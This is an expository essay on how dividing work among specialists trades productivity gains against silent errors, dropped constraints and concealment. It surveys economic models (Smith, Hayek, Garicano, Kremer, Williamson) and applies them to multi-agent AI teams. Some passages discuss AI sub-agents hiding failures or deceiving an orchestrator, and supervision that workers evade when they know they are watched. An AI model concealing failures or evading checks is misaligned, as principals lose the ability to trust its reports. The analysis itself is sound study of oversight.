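# Specialisation and the division of knowledge: what is gained by delegating, and what is lost to error and concealment

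## What it means to delegate to parts that do not understand the whole

Delegation means giving a task, and some freedom in how to do it, to another person, program or AI agent. The one who assigns the task is the principal, and the one who carries it out is the delegate. A surgeon delegates to an anaesthetist, a publisher to a printer, and a large computer program to small ones that sort lists or fetch files. In such arrangements, each delegate has the knowledge its own job requires and little else, while the principal has some knowledge of every job but rarely enough to do them all. This is a division of knowledge, in which no part has all the knowledge that the whole uses.

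The case for specialisation dates back to at least the fourth century BC, when Xenophon observed that a man of many trades cannot be good at all of them, and that in a large city one man could live by stitching shoes while another only cut them out (quoted in AdamSmithWorks' *Division of Labor, Part 1*, 2019). The same narrow focus can let mistakes through, because someone who only stitches has little reason to notice that the leather was cut a size too small, and the customer may be the first to find out. Whether the gain outweighs this risk depends on the work, who can check it, and what the delegates have reason to hide.

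### Why divide knowledge at all

The argument starts from a limit on attention. In a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). A manager with forty reports to read in one afternoon will read most of them badly.

Learning time is scarce too. Jones (2008) points out in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* that people are born knowing very little and absorb knowledge at a limited rate, so each generation of inventors has more to learn before it reaches the edge of what others already know. Inventors can study for longer or study a narrower field, and Jones found signs of both in American patent records. Inventors were older at their first patent, those who worked alone became less likely to switch technical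 fields, and the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 at the end of the 1990s. The number of names on a patent is an imperfect measure of teamwork, since customs about whom to list can change, but it rose in all 36 technical categories.

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) argue that a typical worker in a rich economy has a much smaller share of the knowledge in use than a worker in a simple one. They repeat in earnest the joke that an expert knows "more and more about less and less". They estimate that at most 15 per cent of physicians specialised in the nineteenth century, against more than 75 per cent of American physicians by the late twentieth.

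Adam Smith gave the best-known figures for the gain from dividing labour in *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Making a pin took about eighteen operations, from drawing out the wire to putting the finished pins into paper. Smith had seen a small workshop where ten men, some of them handling two or three operations each, made about twelve pounds of pins a day. At more than 4,000 pins to the pound, that is about 48,000 pins, or 4,800 a man. Smith reckoned that none of them, working alone and untrained in the trade, could have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one. By his estimate, dividing the work raised each man's output at least 240-fold, and perhaps 4,800-fold.

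That comparison overstates the gain from dividing the work. Smith's lone pin-maker has never learned the trade, so the figure also includes the effect of knowing how to make pins. Smith's nail-makers are a fairer test. A blacksmith who made nails only some of the time could make 800 to 1,000 a day, while boys under twenty who had never done anything else could make more than 2,300. Specialising therefore raised output two or three times, which is a large gain but far less than 240 times. Smith attributed the gain to practice, the time people save by not changing tasks, and the machines they invent when they concentrate on one simple object.

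*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is about knowledge that nobody could collect, unlike the eighteen operations of pin-making, which anyone with enough patience could learn. The facts on which an economy runs exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. Hayek wrote that this knowledge is "not given to anyone in its totality". Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as a machine standing idle, a ship about to leave half empty, or a surplus in somebody's warehouse. Statistics combine these facts and lose the detail that made them useful, so a central planner can't gather what is needed to decide, and decisions have to be left to people on the spot.

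Those people still need to know something about everyone else, and Hayek argued that they learn it from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its users see that it costs more and use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or a new industry has started buying. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though perhaps only a handful know the cause.

Hayek argued that a market can coordinate people who each see only part of it, provided their fields of vision overlap enough for the relevant facts to pass from one to the next. Inside a firm or a team of AI agents, there is usually no price to convey those facts. A written brief, a specification or a manager's memory has to convey them instead, and the delegate may never learn what the brief leaves out.

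Whoever combines the work of specialists relies on more knowledge than they have, so they cannot check all of it. Only another anaesthetist can properly judge an anaesthetist's choice of dose. This matters less when work is far easier to check than to do. Anyone can see when a pin is bent, for example. Jones describes how Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but they relied on Federico Faggin to turn the design into a working chip, which neither of them knew how to do. Hoff could not have followed every step of Faggin's work as an equal, but he could see whether the chip ran.

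Size also makes checking harder. Smith noted that a visitor to a small workshop can see every branch of the work at once, while in a large industry each branch employs so many people that nobody sees more than one branch at a time. He was explaining why people overlook the division of labour in large industries, but the same explanation applies to why they overlook mistakes there.

### Silent errors, dropped constraints and concealment

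When a principal cannot check everything, team members may shirk, coordinate poorly or send each other misleading messages. These are different problems, but they are often grouped together. Becker and Murphy, for example, count all three as costs of coordinating specialists. This grouping suits their aim of working out how large a team should be, but it is less useful to someone trying to prevent a particular failure.

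Suppose a charity pays for home visits to people over 75, to fix loose carpets and bad lighting, and its trustees want a report on whether the visits prevent falls. A manager divides the work. A researcher collects records from three hospitals, an analyst calculates the change in falls, and an editor writes the report.

A silent error is a mistake that the part making it does not notice or report, so it passes into the whole. Two of the hospitals count patients, but the third counts visits, so a patient who comes in three times is counted three times. The researcher misses this and puts all the numbers in one column. The analyst does the arithmetic correctly, and the editor writes clearly that admissions for falls dropped by 18 per cent. Nobody meant to mislead anyone, but each stage made the mistake harder to find, because the column does not show how each hospital counted and the editor's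 sentence does not show the figures in the column.

A dropped constraint is a requirement of the whole task that disappears because no subtask states it. The trustees told the manager at the outset that nothing in the report may identify a patient. The manager then asked the researcher for records by village, the analyst for the places where the visits had worked best, and the editor for a vivid example. The report describes a woman of 94 who used to fall every month and has not fallen since. She lives in a hamlet of thirty people, so every neighbour will know who she is, even though all three delegates did exactly what the manager asked.

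Engineers distinguish verification from validation. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the need behind them. If the manager verifies each piece of the report against its brief, every piece will pass. A rule missing from all three briefs will be noticed only if someone validates the finished report by comparing it with what the trustees wanted.

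Concealment is withholding or falsifying information that the principal would want. Suppose the analyst discovers that the 18 per cent drop vanishes without the third hospital, but doesn't mention it because he or she guesses that the manager needs good news before a funding round. Or suppose one month of records never arrives, and the analyst makes up the numbers to hand over a complete series. Economists who study self-interested delegates would call inventing the month a hidden action, because the principal cannot observe it, and the result's fragility hidden information, because the delegate knows about it and the principal does not.

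In all these cases, the trustees may see a readable report with nothing obviously wrong in it, but each problem needed a different remedy. To catch the counting mistake, the manager needed a second person to look at the hospital records, or an analyst who knew enough about the researcher's job to ask what each hospital counted. Urging the researcher to be more candid would not have helped, because the researcher was not hiding anything. The privacy rule needed to be repeated in every brief, and a cleverer analyst would not have made up for its omission. In the case of the invented month, the manager can rely least on the analyst's own account, and only records outside the analyst's control would settle the matter.

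Some remedies work against each other. If the manager had withheld patients' names and villages from the analyst and the editor, the woman in the hamlet would probably have kept her privacy, but the analyst would have lost the best chance of noticing that the same patient was listed three times.

The losses are not always easy to tell apart either. A researcher who discovers the counting mistake a week later and says nothing has turned an error into concealment. An analyst who has a doubt about the column and decides not to look into it is somewhere between the two.

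### The same division among AI agents

AI developers now divide work in much the same way. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text of its own. An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools such as web search or the ability to run code. An agent that splits a task and combines the results is called an orchestrator, and an agent that receives one piece is called a sub-agent. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a working system in which a lead agent plans the research, starts several sub-agents that search in parallel, and writes up what they return.

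The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are chunks of text often shorter than a word. In Anthropic's system, anything beyond 200,000 tokens was dropped, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory before it began. Each sub-agent read its sources in its own window and passed back only a condensed version. The lead agent therefore worked largely from summaries of pages it had never read.

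This resembles Simon's limit on attention, but an AI team divides something different from what a human team divides. The researcher and the analyst at the charity have spent years learning different trades, whereas sub-agents are often copies of the same model or of a cheaper one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes an arrangement in which an expensive model plans and cheaper ones do the work. Such agents differ mainly in their briefs, their tools and the text in their context windows. An orchestrator could often do a sub-agent's job well, but it has not read the same material.

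This makes the brief very important. Anthropic found that short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage" led one sub-agent to investigate the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

These teams have become very large. In November 2026, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop and has drivers, file storage and a login screen. A similar team took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. No person could have read everything that either team produced. This matters much less for the proof, because Lean rejects any step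 that does not follow, and a mathematician need only confirm that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. A successful start-up does not give the same assurance about the operating system, which could still have a flaw that lets someone bypass the login screen.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines two failures that correspond roughly to silent error and concealment. A hallucination is inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact, and deception is systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. A sub-agent's citation of a study that does not exist could be either, and a reader cannot tell which from the citation alone. People also tend to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny, which the glossary calls automation bias, so the person at the top may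 check even less than they could.

Suppose three sub-agents replace the charity's staff. Even if each follows its brief exactly and would refuse an open request to expose a patient, the finished report can still expose one when a constraint has been dropped. The question of composition is whether the whole has a property that every part has, and it arises for reliability and honesty as much as for privacy.

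### What could settle the question

Several kinds of evidence help show when the gain is worth the losses. Economic models derive consequences from stated assumptions. They can show that a best degree of specialisation exists, but not how close a real firm is to it. Design arguments from software and AI give reasons for building systems whose parts know little, but they rest more on experience than on measurement. Statistics on firms and software projects cover real work at full scale, but managers choose how to divide that work, so a correlation may reflect their reasons for choosing. Experiments with people can isolate a cause, usually in short tasks with small stakes. Researchers can run the same task hundreds of times with AI teams and read every message, though the AI models soon go out of date. Investigations of failures trace how a particular mistake or lie went undetected, but they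 provide little evidence of how often that happens, because people rarely investigate projects that went well.

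## Economic models of the gains from specialised knowledge

### The best size for a team

Becker and Murphy put the gain from specialising and the cost of combining specialists into one equation. In their model, a product needs a very large number of tasks, all essential, so output can be no higher than output on the least productive task. A team of n initially identical workers divides the tasks equally, and each worker splits the time for a task between learning it and doing it.

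With n people, each task gets n times as much time as a lone worker could give it. Output on the task grows by more than n, because the worker also has longer to become good at it. Becker and Murphy write the increase as n^(1+θ), where θ (theta) measures how much output gains from time spent learning. Dividing by the n people in the team gives output per head, B:

B = A·H^γ·n^θ

H is general knowledge, which makes any particular task easier to learn. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much it helps, and A is a constant. If θ is one half, B grows with the square root of n, so a team four times as large produces twice as much per head.

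Becker and Murphy disagree with Adam Smith's view that the size of the market is the main limit on the division of labour. They point out that any large city has many paediatricians with almost the same skills, who could divide childhood diseases among themselves but don't. If the gains from specialisation were all that mattered, everyone in a market would belong to one team. But parents often don't know what is wrong with a child, and would have to take the child to several narrow specialists to find out. Doctors do specialise in children's cancers and liver diseases, which require enough knowledge to justify the trouble.

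The trouble is a coordination cost, C(n), which rises with the size of the team. What each member is left with is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

and the best team size is the one at which an extra member would add as much to C as to B.

Suppose that each member of a team of n people produces B = 10√n and loses C = n to coordination. A person working alone produces 10, loses 1 and keeps 9. The marginal gain from a larger team is 5/√n and the marginal loss is 1, so the best team has 25 people, each of whom produces 50, loses 25 and keeps 25. Now suppose that coordination losses halve for a team of any given size, so that C = n/2. The best team grows to 100 people, each of whom produces 100, loses 50 and keeps 50. Each member loses twice as much to coordination as before because the team is four times as large. A firm may therefore be well organised even if its staff spend half their time in meetings.

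Growth in general knowledge also makes the best team larger. If it doubles output at every team size, so that B = 20√n while C is still n, the best team again has 100 people, and each keeps 100. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why jobs become narrower as countries grow richer. In their model, knowledge raises the return to specialising, and specialising in turn raises the return to acquiring more knowledge.

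The model's weak part is C(n), which covers shirking, confusion and misleading messages without modelling any of them. C depends only on the number of people, apart from a factor that raises or lowers it for teams of every size. So C could be the same for a team of 25 honest people who misunderstand each other as for a team of 25 who think clearly but lie.

Becker and Murphy also assume that teams settle on the best size, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets. Choosing that size requires someone to know C. Suppose that C is n, but half of it is losses from mistakes and false reports that nobody traces to their source. A manager who counts only the visible half will choose a team of 100. Each member then produces 100 at a cost of 100, which leaves no net gain, and would have done better working alone.

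### Passing exceptions upwards

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled how an organisation should divide knowledge among its members when learning is expensive and nobody can tell in advance who will be able to solve a problem. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, describe the model and the work that grew out of it.

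A worker spends one unit of time on a problem and produces one unit of output if they can solve it. Some problems come up more often than others, but all take the same effort to learn to solve. Someone working alone therefore learns to solve the most common problems first and stops when the next one is too rare to be worth the effort.

In an organisation, a worker who is stuck can ask for help. Each request takes up a fraction h of the helper's time, whether or not the helper knows the answer. Under these conditions the most efficient arrangement is management by exception, in which workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to a manager, who learns to solve only less common ones and does no production. Problems the manager cannot solve can go up another level to someone who has learned to solve even rarer ones.

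The proof uses an exchange. If a manager knows how to solve some problems that come up more often than some of those the workers can solve, they can swap these more common problems for an equal number of the less common ones. Everyone has as much to learn as before, and the organisation can solve the same problems, but the workers need to ask for help less often. Such swaps keep saving time until the workers know how to solve all the common problems.

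The argument depends on problems arriving without labels. If every customer's call came marked "billing" or "broken router", it could go straight to the right specialist and nobody would need to pass it upwards.

How many workers one manager can help depends on how often they ask. If there are n0 workers and they can solve a share F(z0) of the problems they meet, where z0 is what they have learned, the manager's time limit is

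1 ≥ h·n0·(1 − F(z0))

Suppose that each worker faces one problem per period and can solve 80 per cent of them, and that each request for help takes up a tenth of a manager's period (h = 0.1). Each worker asks for help a fifth of the time and so uses 0.02 of the manager's time, which lets one manager serve 50 workers. If the manager's help raises the share solved to 95 per cent, the 51 people solve 47.5 problems per period. If all 51 worked alone, they would solve 40.8. The organisation loses the 0.8 problems the manager would have solved as a worker, but the manager's help lets the other 50 solve 7.5 more.

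If learning were free, teaching everyone the hard cases would do slightly better, with 48.45 problems solved. Suppose instead that each person who learns them gives up the equivalent of a tenth of a solved problem. The table leaves out what people give up to learn the common cases, because it is almost the same in all three arrangements.

| Arrangement of 51 people | Problems solved | Cost of learning the hard cases | Net |
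|---|---|---|---|
| All work alone and know only the common cases | 40.8 | 0 | 40.8 |
| All work alone and know the hard cases too | 48.45 | 5.1 | 43.35 |
| One manager knows the hard cases and helps 50 workers | 47.5 | 0.1 | 47.4 |

Teaching everyone to solve the hard cases is best only if learning them lowers each person's output by less than about 0.02 of a solved problem, because each of the 50 people would use that knowledge in only 15 problems out of 100.

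A database that makes answers easier to learn lets workers solve more problems by themselves, whereas better communication, which lowers h, makes it worthwhile for them to ask more and learn less. At h = 0.05, the manager in the example could serve 100 workers, or 50 workers who fail twice as often. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also show that a firm that grows by adding a level of management should then employ less knowledgeable people at the levels below. Researchers have tested this prediction on French manufacturers, and other predictions on American law firms.

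The manager in this model has no reason to learn the common cases, since workers never pass them up. That saves a good deal of learning, but it leaves nobody above the workers who knows the answers to routine problems and can check the workers' answers against them.

### When a worker does not notice the failure

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe a worker who cannot solve a problem as knowing only that he or she lacks the solution. The hierarchy is useful because the worker does not know who has the solution. But workers always notice when they have failed, and in the basic model they always report it.

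Suppose the 50 workers notice only half of their failures. They meet ten problems they cannot solve, send five to the manager and give wrong answers to the other five. If the five they send are a fair sample, the manager solves 3.75 of them, and the organisation solves 43.75 problems instead of 47.5. The advantage over working alone shrinks from 6.7 problems to about three. If the workers noticed none of their failures, the 51 people would solve 40 problems, fewer than if the manager had stayed in production.

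The organisation's records would look better than in the original example, with 1.25 problems out of 50 openly unsolved instead of 2.5, because the five wrong answers count as successes. The manager would also be idle half the time, and an owner who saw this might well give the manager another 50 workers.

A worker who hides a failure, perhaps for fear of looking incompetent, produces the same figures as one who doesn't notice it, but the remedies differ. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg summarise work by Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo on a market for advice in which people can exaggerate their expertise or misstate how hard a problem is. Simple payments for each piece of advice are then inefficient. It is better for the expert to own the output and pay the producers partly by results, much as partners in a professional firm pay their associates. Paying by results gives people a reason to report a problem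 accurately, and perhaps to recheck their work, but it can't make them report a failure they haven't noticed.

### Why closer dependence can make jobs narrower again

In Garicano's model, one worker's solution never has to fit another's, but in much real work it does. *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003) gives an example from Kodak, where several groups designed different parts of a camera at the same time from the same basic plan. Each group made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, and the parts did not fit together when it was time to assemble the camera.

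Kodak could have made one group responsible for more of the camera, had the groups talk to each other more, or forbidden them to depart from the plan. Becker and Murphy overlook the last option because they treat the need for coordination as given. Dessein and Santos argue that an organisation partly chooses how much coordination it needs when it decides how much freedom to give its staff.

In their model there are n tasks, and each has a main action that should suit local conditions which only the person doing the task can see. Every other task has to match that action. A person holds t tasks and can match those perfectly, but messages to other people get through only with probability p. It is then best for people to respond only partly to what they see. The fraction of the full adjustment that they should make is

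φ / (φ + b), where b = β(n − t)(1 − p)

Here φ (phi) is the importance of suiting local conditions, and β (beta) is the importance of matching the other tasks. If 12 people each hold one task, φ is 3 and no messages get through, then at a β of 0.1 people should make 73 per cent of the adjustment that would fully suit local conditions. They should make 21 per cent of it at a β of 1, and less than 3 per cent at a β of 10.

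This is why specialisation can first fall and then rise as tasks become more interdependent. When tasks hardly affect each other, each person can hold one task and adjust it as they see fit. As matching becomes more important, these separate adjustments start to clash, and it helps to give each person several related tasks. When matching matters a great deal, the organisation does better to hold everyone to the plan. Because people then make almost no adjustments, few clashes remain for broad jobs to prevent, and each person can go back to a single task. For a given breadth of job and quality of communication, the turning point comes where people should make exactly half of the full adjustment. If local conditions matter enough, the return to narrow jobs may never happen.

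Easier communication can have a similarly uneven effect on the breadth of jobs. In one numerical example, Dessein and Santos find that people should hold one task each while communication is difficult. Once it is easy enough, the organisation can let them adapt their work, and broader jobs help to keep those adaptations consistent. When communication is easier still, people can keep them consistent mostly by talking, and single tasks are best again. Becker and Murphy would expect jobs to become steadily narrower as coordination gets easier. Dessein and Santos were trying to explain why many firms had instead broadened jobs while information technology was improving.

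Holding everyone to a plan discards the facts about particular times and places that Hayek wanted the person on the spot to use. That loss is worth accepting for some requirements and not for others. The charity's privacy rule, for instance, is better as a fixed instruction than left to each person's judgement, since one breach by anyone spoils the whole report. People can safely differ in how they illustrate the findings. Dessein and Santos assume that everyone wants the organisation to do well, so the workers in their model misunderstand each other but never mislead.

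### AI as a worker or as an adviser

An AI system can take either role in Garicano's hierarchy, attempting problems itself or advising people who get stuck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models the effects on output and wages in each case. In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve. All AI agents have the same knowledge because they are copies of one system, and computing power is so plentiful that there are more of them than people can work with.

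The time limit from Garicano's model applies to AI workers too. If each request for help takes half a unit of a person's time, one person can supervise about 3.5 AI agents that solve 42.5 per cent of their problems, or about 13 that solve 85 per cent.

Ide and Talamàs first let AI do both routine work and advising. If the AI knows about as much as the people who used to do routine work, the most knowledgeable people switch to supervising AI agents. Some of the better human workers become advisers, and the remaining workers solve fewer problems because their advisers know less than before. The least knowledgeable people can lose, unless the AI is good enough to make their advisers much cheaper. If the AI instead knows as much as the former advisers, it becomes a cheap source of help. The least knowledgeable people then gain, while some human advisers go back to routine work.

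The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, as long as giving help does not take too much of their time and the AI cannot solve everything. A person who knows exactly as much as the AI always loses, because any firm can rent a substitute.

Suppose now that a law or a technical limit allows AI only to advise. Total output is lower than if AI could also act as a worker, because some computing power stands idle. But the least knowledgeable people do at least as well as they would with no AI or with AI that could take their jobs, and strictly better once the AI knows enough for anyone to use it. The most knowledgeable people lose the cheap AI workers they could have supervised. A government deciding how far AI may act by itself would therefore choose between more output and more equal wages.

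In this model, no firm uses AI as both worker and adviser, because an AI adviser could not solve any problem that an identical AI worker had failed to solve. Yet developers do build teams in which an orchestrator directs copies of itself. Any gain from those teams must come from something the model leaves out, such as reading more text in parallel than fits into one context window.

### Knowledge that cannot be ranked on one scale

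A person and an AI system are each better at some things, so a single scale of knowledge, which implies that an adviser can do everything a worker can, describes them poorly. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) give knowledge two dimensions. A problem requires enough of both, and the AI is stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. To isolate the effect of having two dimensions, they assume that a person takes just as long to deal with a referred problem as to start a new one.

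In one of their examples, the person and the AI can both solve 10 out of 100 problems, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. A person who takes problems at random solves 30 per cent of them. If the AI tries every problem first and passes on the 60 it cannot solve, the person solves 20 of those, or 33 per cent. The person's success rate rises because the AI removes 10 problems the person could have solved, but also 30 that would have wasted the person's time.

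This could not happen if knowledge were ranked on a single scale. A less knowledgeable worker would then solve only problems that the adviser could also have solved, leaving problems that are harder than a random selection. Passing them up would be worthwhile only because giving advice is quicker than doing the whole job.

Suppose the AI improves where it was weak, learning to solve 9 of the 20 problems that had needed a person and 22 of the 40 that nobody could solve. It now hands over only 29 problems, of which the person solves 11, or 38 per cent. The person is needed for fewer problems but solves more per hour. Because computing power is plentiful, this success rate is also the person's wage in the model, so the wage rises. If the AI had instead learned to solve 11 of the 20 and 20 of the 40, the success rate would have fallen to 31 per cent.

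This makes it misleading to measure a person's contribution, as researchers often do, by the difference between an AI's performance alone and its performance alongside the person. In the example with the rising wage, that difference shrinks from 20 problems to 11, even though an hour of the person's time has become more valuable.

So far, neither the person nor the AI can build on the other's partial answer. For some of the 40 problems that neither can solve, the person lacks one kind of knowledge and the AI lacks the other. They could solve these if they combined what they know. Ide and Talamàs show that when people and AI can combine their knowledge perfectly, improving the AI in its weak dimension always lowers wages, because every problem the AI stops handing over is one that a person was helping to solve.

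They also assume that an agent finds out whether it can solve a problem by trying. That may be reasonable for a program that either runs or crashes, but much less so for a legal memo or a summary of research. Suppose that the AI in the original example recognises only 30 of its 60 failures, and that these are representative of all 60. The person receives 30 problems and solves 10, so together they solve 50 out of 100 instead of 60. The person still succeeds one time in three, so they could not tell from their own work that 30 wrong answers had gone out as right ones.

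## Models of how errors build up as work is divided

The 30 wrong answers in that example spoiled 30 problems out of 100 and left the other 70 unaffected. Mistakes do more harm when the pieces of work have to form one product. The charity's trustees asked one question, and a single miscounted column gave them the wrong answer.

### When every part has to be right

Suppose that a product has n parts, that each part has a probability p of being wrong, and that one wrong part spoils the whole. If mistakes are independent, so that a mistake in one part makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, every part is right with probability (1 − p)^n. The product therefore fails with probability

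1 − (1 − p)^n

If each part has a 2 per cent chance of containing a mistake, a product with ten parts fails 18 per cent of the time, and one with a hundred parts fails 87 per cent of the time. If a checker looks at every part and catches three mistakes in four, and these are corrected, the chance that a mistake survives in any one part falls to 0.5 per cent. The ten-part product then fails about 5 per cent of the time.

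The failure rate in this calculation does not depend on how many people did the work. One person who made all ten parts with the same care would also fail 18 per cent of the time. Dividing the work changes the failure rate only if it changes p or creates new opportunities for mistakes. If specialists make half as many mistakes as a generalist, the failure rate drops to just under 10 per cent. But ten specialists working in sequence need nine handoffs, and if one handoff in a hundred goes wrong, the failure rate rises to 17 per cent, which removes nearly all the benefit of specialising.

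Long chains are much safer when mistakes are caught immediately. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses the case where a perfect check follows every step and a failed step is tried again. The job then takes n/(1 − p) step attempts on average, or about 102 for a hundred steps at p = 2 per cent, and no error survives. If each mistake instead meant restarting the whole job, it would take about 327 step attempts on average. Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, one of whom loses a whole unfinished watch at every interruption, uses similar arithmetic.

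Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of firms on the same multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold made its O-rings, a kind of seal, malfunction. Kremer defines a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does a task. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

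n·B·q1·q2·…·qn

where B is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. Ten workers with a q of 0.98 deliver 82 per cent of the full value, and ten with a q of 0.95 deliver 60 per cent. A difference of three points in skill thus raises output by more than a third, which Kremer offers as one reason why productivity differs so much between rich and poor countries.

In this model a firm can't make up for poor work by hiring more mediocre workers. Spreading good workers around also lowers total output. Suppose a product requires two tasks, and a firm has two workers with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of value, while two mixed pairs give 0.45 each, or 0.90 in total. Firms whose other workers are reliable therefore bid the most for one more reliable worker. By the same reasoning, a principal with nine excellent delegates loses more from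 a careless tenth than a principal whose other nine are careless too.

The order of the work also matters if workers can spot a ruined piece and stop. A late mistake destroys more finished work than an early one, so the most skilled people belong at the later stages. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt, who had one assistant prepare the canvas and another paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself if the result was acceptable.

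### Checkers that share the workers' mistakes

The drop from 18 to 5 per cent depends on the checker's blind spots having nothing to do with the workers' mistakes. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, a paper that applies ideas from biology to teams of AI agents, gives the chance that a worker makes a mistake and the checker misses it as

p·m + ρ·√(p(1 − p)·m(1 − m))

Here m is the chance that the checker would miss a mistake, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between mistakes and misses. With p at 2 per cent and m at 25 per cent, a correlation of zero gives the 0.5 per cent used above. At a correlation of 0.1, the checker misses 55 per cent of the mistakes workers make, and the ten-part product fails more than 10 per cent of the time. The highest correlation these values of p and m allow is about 0.25, which would look weak in most settings. At that level the checker misses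 every mistake, and the product fails 18 per cent of the time, as it would without a checker.

Workers and checkers come to share mistakes by learning from the same teacher or relying on the same source. Banu cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two copies of one AI model have much more in common than two programmers. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) notes that shared model errors can invalidate its theorem, which assumes that agents err independently.

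Dividing the work may help here. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) predicts that a checker starting with a fresh context window will share fewer of the original agent's errors than that agent does when it rereads its own work. The prediction still needs testing, but if it holds, handoffs between agents are good places to check. However, like the charity's analyst, a fresh reader may lack the background needed to spot a mistake.

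If the parts shared their errors, so that all ten were always right or wrong together, only 2 per cent of products would fail, because the mistakes would all occur in the same few products. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which treats an AI model's reasoning as a chain of steps, accordingly gives 1 − (1 − p)^n as an upper limit on the chance that the chain fails, reached when the errors are independent. But when every part contains the same mistake, comparing the parts does not reveal it, because they agree.

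### Losses down a chain of command

Instructions and reports can go wrong on the way even if everyone does their own task well. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used this to explain why firms do not grow for ever. In the model, α (alpha) is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If the fraction is the same at every step, then in a firm with n levels

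α^(n−1)

of what the top intended survives at the bottom. With α at 0.9 and five levels, there are four steps, and 66 per cent survives.

Whether that is enough depends on wages. Suppose that every manager has ten subordinates and earns twice as much as each of them, and that a production worker earns 1 and would produce 2 if the top manager's intentions reached them in full. A firm with four levels has 1,000 production workers and makes a profit of 210. With five levels it has 10,000 and makes 626. With six levels it has 100,000 and loses almost 6,900, because the added level reduces each production worker's output.

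The limit is very sensitive to α. If α were 0.95, the same firm would do best with ten levels and a billion production workers. The model shows that a limit exists whenever α is below one, but it is a poor guide to where a real firm would reach that limit.

Williamson's evidence came partly from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing along a line. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's example of an owl that became a recognisable cat after eighteen people redrew it in turn. Each of Bartlett's subjects could be satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson added that top managers have limited attention, so when the firm grows they must give up detail about the old parts to learn about the new ones. Both losses occur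 even if everyone wants the same thing, and they are worse if subordinates have aims of their own.

Multiplying the fractions assumes that nobody further down repairs a garbled message. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption by arguing that even a faithful messenger can preserve only what was still correct on arrival. But a foreman who knows an order's purpose can sometimes see that it makes no sense and ask about it. An organisation that tells people only what their own task requires will have fewer such foremen, and so a lower α.

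Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* that the limit depends on whether workers know when they are being watched. Mookherjee (2009) outlines the argument in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Employees dislike effort, and the firm docks their pay for any idleness it discovers. An owner can watch only so many people before each feels safe to slack, so the owner hires supervisors and watches them instead.

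If employees know when someone is watching, they work only at those times. An owner with 40 hours a week for supervision then gets 40 hours of work out of all the supervisors together, and they get 40 hours out of all the workers together. Adding more levels cannot raise that total. If checks are unpredictable, one supervisor can keep several people at work because the supervisor might turn up at any moment. The owner can then repeat at every level an arrangement that worked with a few employees. As long as supervising those few earned the owner more than producing alone, profit grows without limit as the firm adds levels.

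Calvo and Wellisz explained slacking, whereas the loss Williamson modelled also includes misunderstanding. A surprise visit may frighten an idle clerk into working, but it does not help a conscientious one who received the wrong instruction, unless the visitor knows what the instruction should have been. Calvo and Wellisz's result also requires supervisors to report truthfully what they see.

Economists have not settled the matter. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the reply as resting on "brave additional assumptions", while Mookherjee finds that it holds in several more realistic versions of the model. In a version by Qian, each supervisor's effort also directly multiplies the firm's output, and growth is again limited if nobody can be induced to work all the time. Mookherjee objects that Qian does not explain why a supervisor's effort should matter except through the people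 supervised. Garbled instructions would be one reason. Goubko and Mishin find in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that reasonable parameter values in their own model can produce either limited or unlimited growth.

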